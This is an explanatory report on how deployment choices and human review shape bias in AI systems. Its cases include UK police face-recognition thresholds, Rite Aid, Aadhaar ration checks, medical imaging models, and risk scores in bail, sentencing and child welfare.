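Even if a developer chooses a good target and cleans up the training records, the system may make more errors, or different ones, once a deployer starts using it, although the model itself hasn't changed. The people it is used on may differ from those in the training data, or the cameras supplying its images may be worse. The deployer also picks a threshold, decides where to install the system, and may use it for a job its developers didn't intend. With a language model, the deployer's written instructions are another setting that can affect errors.

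Face recognition is a good case to study because the same few products are used in many settings. The software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with the lists for stored pictures. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and any pair that scores above a set threshold counts as a possible match.

### The UK police database search

UK police can search for an unidentified person's face, from a security camera or doorbell picture for example, among about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests it disclosed in December 2025. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full results of its evaluation of the search algorithm, which is made by Cognitec.

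The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody images, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. In 3,513 searches the database also held a picture of the volunteer, and the software ranked that picture first in 3,510 of them. This result applies only to people who are in the database. If a person isn't, a search with no threshold still returns the closest faces, all of which belong to other people.

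NPL therefore ran another 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database. The false positive rate in the table below is the share of those searches that returned at least one candidate above the threshold.

| Threshold | True matches found, everyone | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, White women | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
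| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches. At 0.70, it made them in about half of searches for Black people and one in nine searches for White people. A false match puts the person in the returned custody photograph at risk, not the unidentified person in the submitted picture. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnic group.

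The size of the bias depends on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that at certain settings Black women get false positives almost 100 times as often as white women, which matches the 0.80 row. At 0.70 the ratio is about five, but the difference between the two rates is 57 percentage points, up from 10 at 0.80. An auditor who looked only at ratios would conclude that lowering the threshold had made the system fairer. The ratios at 0.80 are also unreliable, because a White rate of 0.04% is unlikely to be based on more than one or two false matches.

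Raising the threshold removes the unequal false positives but introduces unequal false negatives. At 0.90, the software found the true match for 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of White and 86.9% of Black volunteers, and NPL judged these differences statistically significant. This seems a good trade for a suspect search, because a false match can send officers to the wrong person's home, while a missed match leaves the police where they were before they searched.

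### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Its documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number returning a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500.

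The council's percentages don't separate right from wrong among those possible matches, so they don't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the NPL test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost 8 percentage points of true matches and eliminated all the false ones, which suggests that many of the lost leads were worthless. But NPL used clear photographs. A true match from a blurred image gets a lower score, so the police may have lost a larger share of real matches than the test implies. They could have found out by following up a sample of leads from each setting and counting how many identified the right person.

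The Home Office and the police chiefs declined to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in force now, but the *Summary* reports a rate of true matches of over 99% at the police's operational setting. In NPL's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 and below reach that rate, and in that range the false positive rates differ sharply between groups. The Home Office says the algorithm is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". If the 99% figure comes from NPL's test, those circumstances include the police's normal setting.

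Disclosure was slow too. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

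The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". That leaves the outcome with whoever chooses the settings. In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published an inspection of these searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, says inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a vendor of face comparison software, attributes to the inspectorate a count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned a possible match. If that percentage counts the same thing as the earlier 56%, the police are using a setting at least as permissive as the one their chiefs briefly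 gave up. (The government announced new safeguards and a watchdog that same month, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).)

### What a threshold means elsewhere

A deployer can't copy a safe threshold from another system because, as NPL warns, scores from different algorithms aren't comparable. In NPL's earlier test of NEC's NeoFace, according to Computer Weekly, two police forces could get equitable results at a threshold of 0.6, which would be a very loose setting for Cognitec's software. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that a statistically significant imbalance began to appear at the slightly lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56.

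The number of stored faces matters as much as the threshold, since each added face is another chance of an accidental resemblance. Computer Weekly gives NeoFace's false match rate at a threshold of 0.6 as one in 60,000 for a list of 1,000 faces and one in 6,000 for a list of 10,000. The Police National Database holds about 100 times as many images as the set NPL searched, so at any given threshold false matches should be more common in police work than in the table above.

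Even the direction of a bias can change from one product to another. In the Cognitec test at 0.90, Black men had the lowest rate of true matches, 83.0%. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) describes two studies of the force's live system. In both, the system identified Black men better than any other group, though the difference was statistically significant in only one.

### Where the cameras are and whom they scan

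If a live face recognition system scans 50,000 people from each of two groups, none of them on the list of wanted faces, a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for group A and 1 in 1,000 for group B would produce 5 false alerts for A and 50 for B. Moving the cameras to a place with a different mix of the two groups would change the total number of false alerts, even if the rates and the total of 100,000 scans stayed the same.

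| Where the deployer puts the cameras | Scans of A | Scans of B | False alerts, A | False alerts, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly where A lives | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9 | 10 |
| Evenly | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5 | 50 |
| Mostly where B lives | 10,000 | 90,000 | 1 | 90 |

The total ranges from 19 to 91 false alerts with no change in the software. Equal error rates wouldn't remove the effect of location. If both groups had a rate of 1 in 1,000, group B in the bottom row would still have nine times as many false alerts as group A.

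The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the commission's complaint of December 2023, about 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. The complaint also alleges that false alerts were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly White ones. By the commission's account, then, Rite Aid had put more of its cameras where the system worked worse. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, so no court tested the evidence. Under the settlement, it accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

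In a police search, the officers determine the mix of faces through the pictures they submit. NPL recalculated its results as if the faces matched the sex and ethnicity of people arrested in England and Wales. White men make up about 69% of that mix but were 29% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men make up 7% of the mix but were 27% of the false candidates, and Black women make up 1% but were 9%. If every group were searched for equally often, Black women's share of the false candidates would be 37%. NPL concludes that the choice of whom to search for can affect the balance between groups more than the algorithm's own bias does.

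Officers also choose whom to scan in the street. South Wales Police used NeoFace on smartphones to check 271 people in 2025. Ethnic minority people were 24% of those selected, compared with about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), again following the Guardian. Even an algorithm with the same error rates for everyone would have exposed them to a larger share of its mistakes than their share of the population.

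### The quality of the pictures

The volunteers' faces in the NPL test were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police pictures are often worse. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectors found users submitting blurred images and images with several faces. Poor pictures can increase bias indirectly, because they lower the scores of true matches. A force that wants to keep finding people then has a reason to lower its threshold, and the gaps between groups in NPL's table are widest at the lower thresholds.

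Rite Aid's problem was in the stored pictures that its system compared shoppers against. According to the complaint, the company enrolled tens of thousands of images, many of them poor ones from store cameras and employees' phones, without adequately checking their quality. The system sometimes matched shoppers to somebody enrolled thousands of miles away, or flagged the same enrolled person in dozens of stores across the country. One person could not have been in all those places, so the company could have found evidence of error in its own alert log.

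Unusable pictures cause a different kind of error. Computer Weekly reports that a review found a sizeable portion of Police Scotland's custody images couldn't be searched, because a software issue had made the captured images too small and compression had then reduced their quality further. A search misses the people in those images when they are the correct match. It also can't match them falsely, so two people with the same criminal record can face different risks because of the equipment at the station that photographed them.

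### A different purpose

Deployment bias, the mismatch between a model's purpose and its use, often involves a shift from assisting a person to acting autonomously, as Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali note in *ECHO* (2026). Something similar can happen in the police search without any change to the software. The Home Office describes the search results as intelligence, to which investigators must add other evidence. Used that way, a list of 20 faces is helpful if the right one is anywhere in it. If an officer treats the top face as an identification, the same list becomes a test with a high false positive rate. The inspectors found that some investigators didn't know the results weren't evidence.

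The best threshold also depends on the purpose of the search. Police use the database to identify missing and dead people as well as suspects. When they are identifying a missing or dead person, a wrong candidate takes up some of an official's time, but a missed one may leave a family without news, so a low threshold makes sense. In a search for a robber, the same threshold puts innocent people on a list of suspects, so a single national setting will suit one of these uses badly.

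### Fingerprints at the ration shop

Many of India's ration shops, which sell subsidised grain to poor households, require customers to pass a fingerprint check against Aadhaar, the national identity system. The check compares the customer with one stored record, so the main danger to an honest customer is a failure to match rather than a false match. A failure can mean going home without food. The check also needs a working scanner and a network connection. Manual work and age wear down fingerprints, so the people most likely to fail include many of those the rations are meant for.

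Failure rates varied widely by location. India's *Economic Survey 2016–17* cited estimates of 49% in Jharkhand and 37% in Rajasthan, but 6% in Gujarat and 5% in one district of Andhra Pradesh. These estimates are old, and they probably combine unreadable fingerprints with failed connections and missing records, so they can't show how much the scanner contributed. Any of these failures has much the same effect on a family at the counter, but a laboratory test of the fingerprint matcher would have caught only some of them.

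Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar ran a large randomised trial of the Aadhaar identity check in Jharkhand, reported in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. The check alone did not reduce the diversion of grain, but it cut benefits by about 10% for households that had not previously registered an Aadhaar number. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list Aadhaar exclusion among real-world failures of data quality, alongside the 2017 Equifax breach.

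### Fairness at one hospital and the next

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the population or conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. It can create a gap in error rates between groups that wasn't there before. For example, a hypothetical model catches 90% of advanced cancers and 60% of early ones, whoever the patient is. At the first hospital, half the cancers in each of two groups are advanced, so the model misses 25% in both, and a developer could correctly certify that its false negative rates are equal there. At the second hospital, 80% of one group's cancers are advanced and only 20% of the other's, perhaps because the second group gets regular screening. The model now misses 16% of cancers in the first group and 34% in the second.

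If only the mix of early and advanced disease changed, the second hospital could predict the gap by reweighting the first one's results. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff et al., 2022) examined whether real shifts are this simple, using models for skin conditions and for hospital records. The researchers tested statistically which relationships in the data differed between sites. They found that several things changed together, making the shifts more complicated than much of the literature assumes. Methods that guarantee fairness after one specific kind of change offer little protection against such combined shifts.

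Models can infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray and may use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Yang and colleagues, in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), trained models on X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans, and used six X-ray datasets from different parts of the world. Methods that suppress the shortcut closed much of the gap between groups on data like the training data, but the improvement often didn't carry over to data from other hospitals. The models that were fairest on other hospitals' data tended to encode the least demographic information. A developer with no data from a new site could use this to choose between models, though it doesn't guarantee that any one model will be fair there.

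Later evidence suggests that broader training hasn't removed the problem. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang and colleagues tested models that learn from images paired with text instead of from labelled diagnoses. Across five X-ray datasets from several countries, these models missed disease more often than radiologists did in groups such as Black and female patients, and most often in Black women. A hospital still has to test a model on its own patients, and test again when it replaces a scanner or starts serving a different area.

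### Where researchers study fairness

Local testing depends on knowing which groups to compare, and most of the research that could guide the choice comes from a few countries. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, analysed 692 publications on AI bias and found that 48.7% had first authors in the United States. The American share was 58.3% in general work on fairness and bias mitigation, which supplies the definitions and benchmarks that applied fields use, and 45.2% in health, the most international field. South Asia, Africa and Latin America contributed little, although researchers in India were first authors of 20 papers.

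Shrestha and colleagues worry that methods from a narrow set of places may not work in others. Their counts show who writes the papers, which is weaker evidence than a test of the methods abroad, and an American author may well study Indian data. At the ration shops, for example, an auditor who checked only the standard categories of race and sex would have had no reason to compare labourers with office workers, or villages with and without a reliable signal. NPL chose its groups to suit the country, using the three largest ethnic groups in the population and in arrest records. Even so, 24 of its 401 volunteers were of mixed or other ethnicity, and it published no separate error rates for them.

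## How people acting on AI output add or remove bias

Much AI output, such as the possible matches from a face search, goes to a person who decides what to do next. That person may ignore the output, disagree with it, or trust it more for some groups than for others. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Overrides can remove a bias in the system's recommendations or add a new one.

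Suppose a hiring system recommends 50 of the 100 applicants in each of two groups, so its impact ratio is 1.0. Reviewers then reject 10 of the recommended applicants in group A and 20 in group B. The employer interviews 40 people from A and 30 from B, so the final impact ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. An auditor who tested only the recommendations would find no disparity. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other two rows start from a system that favours group A.

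| Recommended (A, B) | What reviewers do | Selected (A, B) | System's impact ratio | Final impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | Reject 10 from A and 20 from B | 40, 30 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 50, 30 | Reject 10 from A and 6 from B | 40, 24 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50, 30 | Add 12 from B | 50, 42 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

In the second row, reviewers reject a fifth of the recommended applicants in each group, which leaves the system's disparity unchanged. The ratios can't show whether any of these overrides were correct. If the system had overrated 20 of group B's applicants in the first row, the reviewers would have been right to reject them.

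### Two ways of following advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice even when other information contradicts it. Reviewers with this bias pass on the errors and disparities the system produces. *Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. It can produce a disparity even if the advice is fair.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias and selective adherence. In the first, 605 people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, which the researchers count as evidence against automation bias, although people could still rely too much on both. In the second, 904 people were more likely to follow advice that matched a group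 stereotype (selective adherence), whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits cases, and the researchers suggest that this had made officials more alert to discrimination. Other differences between civil servants and the general public may also explain the result.

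### Whether anyone looks at the output

Advice can affect a decision only if the decision-maker considers it. Virginia judges receive a risk score when sentencing certain nonviolent offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) cites a survey in which only half of the state's judges "always" or "almost always" considered the score, while 38% relied mainly on their own experience.

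Researchers can estimate how often people use an algorithm's output even when nobody recorded it. Kentucky's bail judges had access to a label of low, moderate or high risk for each defendant, but until June 2011 they didn't have to consider it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants just below and just above the boundary between low and moderate. Before the change, those labelled low were 7.9 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Once the law required judges to consider the label, the difference was 9.9 points. If judges who used the label responded to it in the same way in both periods, judges had been using it in about 80% of cases before the change (7.9 divided by 9.9).

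*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examined a child abuse hotline and found that newer workers' decisions matched the risk score more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. The study found no sign that this difference varied by the child's race. Still, a tool's influence may grow as experienced staff leave, even if the software doesn't change.

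### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

The Kentucky law of June 2011 also recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who made up about 90% of cases. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. High-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, served as the comparison group.

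Relative to high-risk defendants, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. Some of this rise could have come from judges starting to look at the risk labels. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants close to the high-risk boundary. The rate also rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could already recognise these defendants as low risk without an algorithm, so the labels are unlikely to explain that increase.

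Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. As McKay (2025) describes in *Who decides?*, judges have an incentive to detain people because everyone can see the mistake when a released person commits a crime, but nobody can see that a person held in jail would have behaved well. If the legislature has recommended release, it shares the blame when a released person commits a crime.

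Judges still ignored much of the advice. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the state's release rate rose by 4 percentage points, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37. (This is a different measure from avoiding money bail, since some defendants pay their bail and go home.)

According to the 2024 version of Albright's paper, the recommendation raised the share of White defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points, but raised the share of Black defendants by only 9.4 points. Before the law, White and Black defendants with low or moderate risk had avoided money bail at similar rates. If judges had followed the recommendations exactly, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than White defendants to receive lenient bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of it came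 from the judges' own choices.

Most of the racial difference in these figures came from differences between judges, not from selective adherence by individual judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for defendants of all races. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the law, the racial difference in the law's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

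Suppose one judge follows 80% of lenient recommendations and another follows 40%. The first receives these recommendations for 90 White and 10 Black defendants, and the second for 50 of each. Neither judge treats the two groups differently, but 92 of the 140 White defendants (66%) get the recommended leniency, compared with 28 of the 60 Black defendants (47%). Teaching each judge to resist stereotypes wouldn't close this gap. The state would have to make courts more consistent in how often their judges follow lenient recommendations.

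### Risk scores at sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's risk-assessment system recommends an alternative to jail or prison for nonviolent offenders who score below a cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac compared people just on either side of the cut-off, who are otherwise much alike. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore paid some attention to the scores, but they diverted only 44% of the people the system recommended for diversion.

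Judges' overrides tended to favor young defendants. Defendants under 23 tend to get high scores because youth is a strong predictor of reoffending, but judges were 6–7 percentage points more likely to divert them than older defendants with the same score and sentencing guidelines. Introducing the scores still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points.

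The evidence on race is weaker. In the higher-risk group, judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than White defendants with similar scores. There was no significant difference in the low-risk group, and no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities statewide. However, among the half of judges who responded most to the scores, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for White defendants. Stevenson and Doleac, who call this part of their analysis exploratory, attribute the rise partly to Black defendants' higher scores and partly to harsher treatment at the same score. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in the state, which also found that the recommendations kept more low-risk offenders out of jail but racial bias persisted.

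It is harder to say whether the leniency toward young people was a bias. The score measures the risk of reoffending, but many judges also consider how much blame a person deserves, and courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who is lenient for that reason will depart from the score even if it is perfectly accurate. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence to the score would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young, a tradeoff that can't be evaluated from how often judges overrode the score.

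### Child-welfare workers and a risk score

The best-known case of people reducing a tool's disparity comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, staff who screen reports of child neglect have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a score from 1 to 20. The first version predicted whether a child would be placed in foster care or reported again within two years. A caseworker recommends whether to investigate and then runs the tool, and a supervisor who sees the recommendation and the score makes the final decision.

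*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' actual decisions with those the county would have made by investigating every child with a high score. It reported that workers had cut the gap in investigation rates between Black and White children from 20 to 9 percentage points. After the county supplied better data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gave corrected figures.

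| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The main result held after the correction, but the claim that the tool alone made more accurate decisions than workers using it did not. The tool's accuracy was 4.5 percentage points higher than the workers' in the original analysis and 2 points lower in the corrected one. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also question the comparison itself, because workers aren't trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

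In interviews, workers described weighing everything they knew about a report and adjusting for what the tool left out. This probably explains some of the reduction. But the 17.9-point gap is what full automation would have produced, a policy the county never adopted, and workers had a gap of only 7.8 points before the tool arrived. The figures therefore show that full automation would have been worse, but not that adding a person to an existing automated process would reduce its bias by the same amount.

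Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, make a similar criticism and instead compare the tool's use with earlier human decisions. In their data from 2010 to 2020, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation before the tool was introduced. Its introduction reduced that gap by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, so independent confirmation would be useful.

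The improvement was concentrated in high-risk reports, where the tool defaults to investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. Decisions also varied less between workers. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges responded unevenly to the same recommendation, which increased a racial gap.

A field experiment gives some support to the idea that a risk score can correct human bias. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills gave child-protection workers access to a risk score for randomly selected cases. Access narrowed the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children, perhaps because a low score prompted workers to judge a Black child as they would any other low-risk child. Only about 4% of children in that system were Black, so the result may not apply in places like Allegheny County, where Black children are involved in over half of reports.

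### A randomised trial of a pretrial score

Researchers who compare decisions before and after a tool is introduced can mistake the effect of some other change for the tool's. Imai and colleagues avoided this by randomising whether the judge in a given case received the Public Safety Assessment, a score meant to help judges decide whom to release before trial. They describe the study as the first randomised trial of the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which uses preliminary data, found little overall effect on decisions. It also found evidence, which the researchers call only suggestive, that the score made decisions less harsh for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky.

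Any such trial has to deal with selective labels, because a court can't observe what a detained person would have done if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Imai and others, 2024) shows how randomisation helps. The following example uses invented numbers and simplifies the judge's choice to releasing or detaining.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
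| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released, and later offended | 105 | 100 |
| Released, and did not offend | 575 | 600 |
| Detained | 320 | 300 |

Nobody knows how many of the detained people would have offended. But random assignment makes the two sets of cases alike on average, so the total number of would-be offenders should be about the same in both. If 5 fewer of them are released, then 5 more must be detained. Likewise, if 25 more harmless people are released, then 25 fewer are detained for no benefit. The trial can therefore measure the change in each kind of error, but not the total number of errors. Researchers can repeat the calculation for each racial group if there are enough cases.

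In the real trial, the score did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions to impose cash bail. This fits Dyevre's literature review in *Man and Machine* (2026), which concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A tool with little influence on decisions can't do much to worsen or reduce bias in them.

### Experiments with biased advice

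In experiments on hiring and lending, people have readily followed AI advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). Participants who received recommendations from a discriminatory AI were as likely to follow them as those who received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, so human oversight didn't prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in decisions, though participants' own prejudices still affected their choices. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

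Wilson and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose its candidates up to 90% of the time. Some remained susceptible to the AI's bias even when they thought its recommendations were poor. Selection of candidates who didn't fit stereotypes about race and status rose by up to 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between the two. The simulated preferences resemble those of real models. *BiasLab* (2026) cites earlier work by Wilson and Caliskan, who found that language models screening résumés favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases.

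The researchers matched the résumés for quality, which helps explain why participants followed the AI so often. When two candidates are equally good, a reviewer loses nothing by accepting the recommendation and can defend each choice individually, so the bias is visible only across many decisions. Real applicants are less evenly matched, so the effect in real hiring may be smaller than the 90% figure suggests, but employers often have to choose between candidates who are nearly equal.

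AI advice can also change the judgements people later make without it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot asked people whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. People chose sad slightly more often, about 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated this tendency, choosing sad 65% of the time. New participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. Over the course of the experiment, their first answers shifted from about 50% sad to about 56%. Participants tended to underestimate the AI's influence.

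Deployers sometimes ask reviewers to record a judgement before they see the system's output, to keep the judgement independent. Glickman and Sharot's result suggests that this protection may weaken if the same people see biased output every day. But their participants judged emotions in strangers' faces, which is very different from reviewing loan applications, and nobody knows how long the effect would last in a workplace. The same research also found that accurate AI made people's judgements more accurate.

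### When human review helps

Review works best when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. For a time, a technical fault in the Allegheny tool produced some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The screeners hadn't been told about the fault, but they had the caller's report and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

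A bias that appears only in group averages is much harder for a reviewer to catch. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a hospital tool underrated Black patients' needs. A doctor can notice that one patient is sicker than the tool's score implies, but can't tell from one patient that the score underrates Black patients more often. The tool's maker responded to the study by saying that the score was "just one of many data elements" used to select patients. Albright cites this defence and answers that recommendations in Kentucky changed judges' decisions even though the judges had plenty of other information.

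Many people the system rates poorly never reach a reviewer. The hospital asked doctors to consider only patients whose scores were above a cut-off. In the hiring example, if reviewers see only the recommended applicants, they can reject people but can't add anyone the system left out. Reviewers reduce the system's disparity only in the third row of that table, where they add applicants from group B, and to do that they need access to the whole pool.

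Reviewers also need time and permission to disagree with the system. If an organisation penalises a wrong override more than a wrong agreement, its staff have good reason to agree. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but assigning a person to the task won't by itself provide the missing information or change these incentives. More discretion doesn't always help either, since it benefited young defendants in Virginia but widened the racial gap in Kentucky.

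### The records needed to tell

To find out what reviewers are doing, a deployer needs a record of each case that includes at least the system's recommendation, the final decision and the reason for any difference. It can use the recommendations and decisions to calculate how often reviewers override the system in each direction for each group. In the first row of the hiring example, reviewers reject 20% of the recommended applicants in group A and 40% in group B. The deployer can then compare people with similar scores to see whether reviewers treat similar recommendations differently between groups.

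Reviewers' stated reasons help to separate corrections from prejudice. If reviewers reject 15 of the 20 applicants from group B for lacking a required licence, the employer can check whether those applicants have one. It should also check whether reviewers approved applicants from group A without one. A reason such as "poor fit" is much harder to test. Reviewers can also invent a respectable reason after they decide, so somebody should compare a sample of stated reasons with the case files.

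The log is much more useful if it also records who the reviewer was and whether they opened the output. The reviewer's identity lets an auditor distinguish the Kentucky pattern, where judges differ from each other, from unequal treatment by the same person. If the reviewer never opened the output, its advice could not have affected the decision. (Kentucky's records don't show what information judges discussed when they set bail, so Albright had to estimate it.) Allegheny County caseworkers make a recommendation before running the tool, which could also provide a record of what staff thought without the score.

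Even a complete log records only what people did with the AI's output, not what they would have done without it. To find out, a deployer can withhold the output in a random share of cases and compare the gap between groups in cases with and without it, as the trials in bail and child protection did.

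## Measuring bias when group labels or outcomes are missing

An employer can compare override rates between groups only if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. It also has to know how the applicants would have performed to judge whether the overrides were right. Auditors often lack one or both kinds of information, and the methods they use to fill the gaps can create or hide a disparity.

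### Finding out who belongs to which group

Group labels are sometimes missing because the law restricts collecting them. US lenders may not discriminate by race, but for most loans other than mortgages they generally may not collect applicants' race either (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). Other organisations lack group labels because they never asked for them.

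Companies can ask people for their group labels, but few may answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has the race or ethnicity of about 6% of its US members from a voluntary survey. Members who volunteer may differ from those who don't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically and got the direction of bias right, but couldn't reliably estimate its size.

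An auditor can also link its records to an official source, such as the voter registers in some southern US states, which include race. This gives self-reported labels for many more people, but someone has to combine names, addresses and sensitive data in one place, and many records won't match. Registered voters also differ from people who aren't registered.

If neither is possible, the auditor can infer group membership from a name and address. This covers nearly everyone at little cost, but many of the labels will be wrong.

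A third party can hold the group labels and return only group totals, so that the deployer never sees anyone's race. Airbnb uses an outside organisation in this way to compare how often hosts accept guests of different races. The arrangement takes time to negotiate, and both sides have to trust the third party, which still has to get the labels by asking people, linking records or inferring them.

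### Inferring race from a name and an address

The usual way to infer missing race and ethnicity labels in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which came out of research on health disparities. It has four steps.

1. Look up the person's surname in a census table that gives the share of people with that name in each racial or ethnic group.
2. For each group, look up the share of its national population that lives in the person's area.
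3. Multiply the two numbers for each group.
4. Divide each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In symbols, for a person with surname *s* in area *g*, the probability of belonging to group *r* is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

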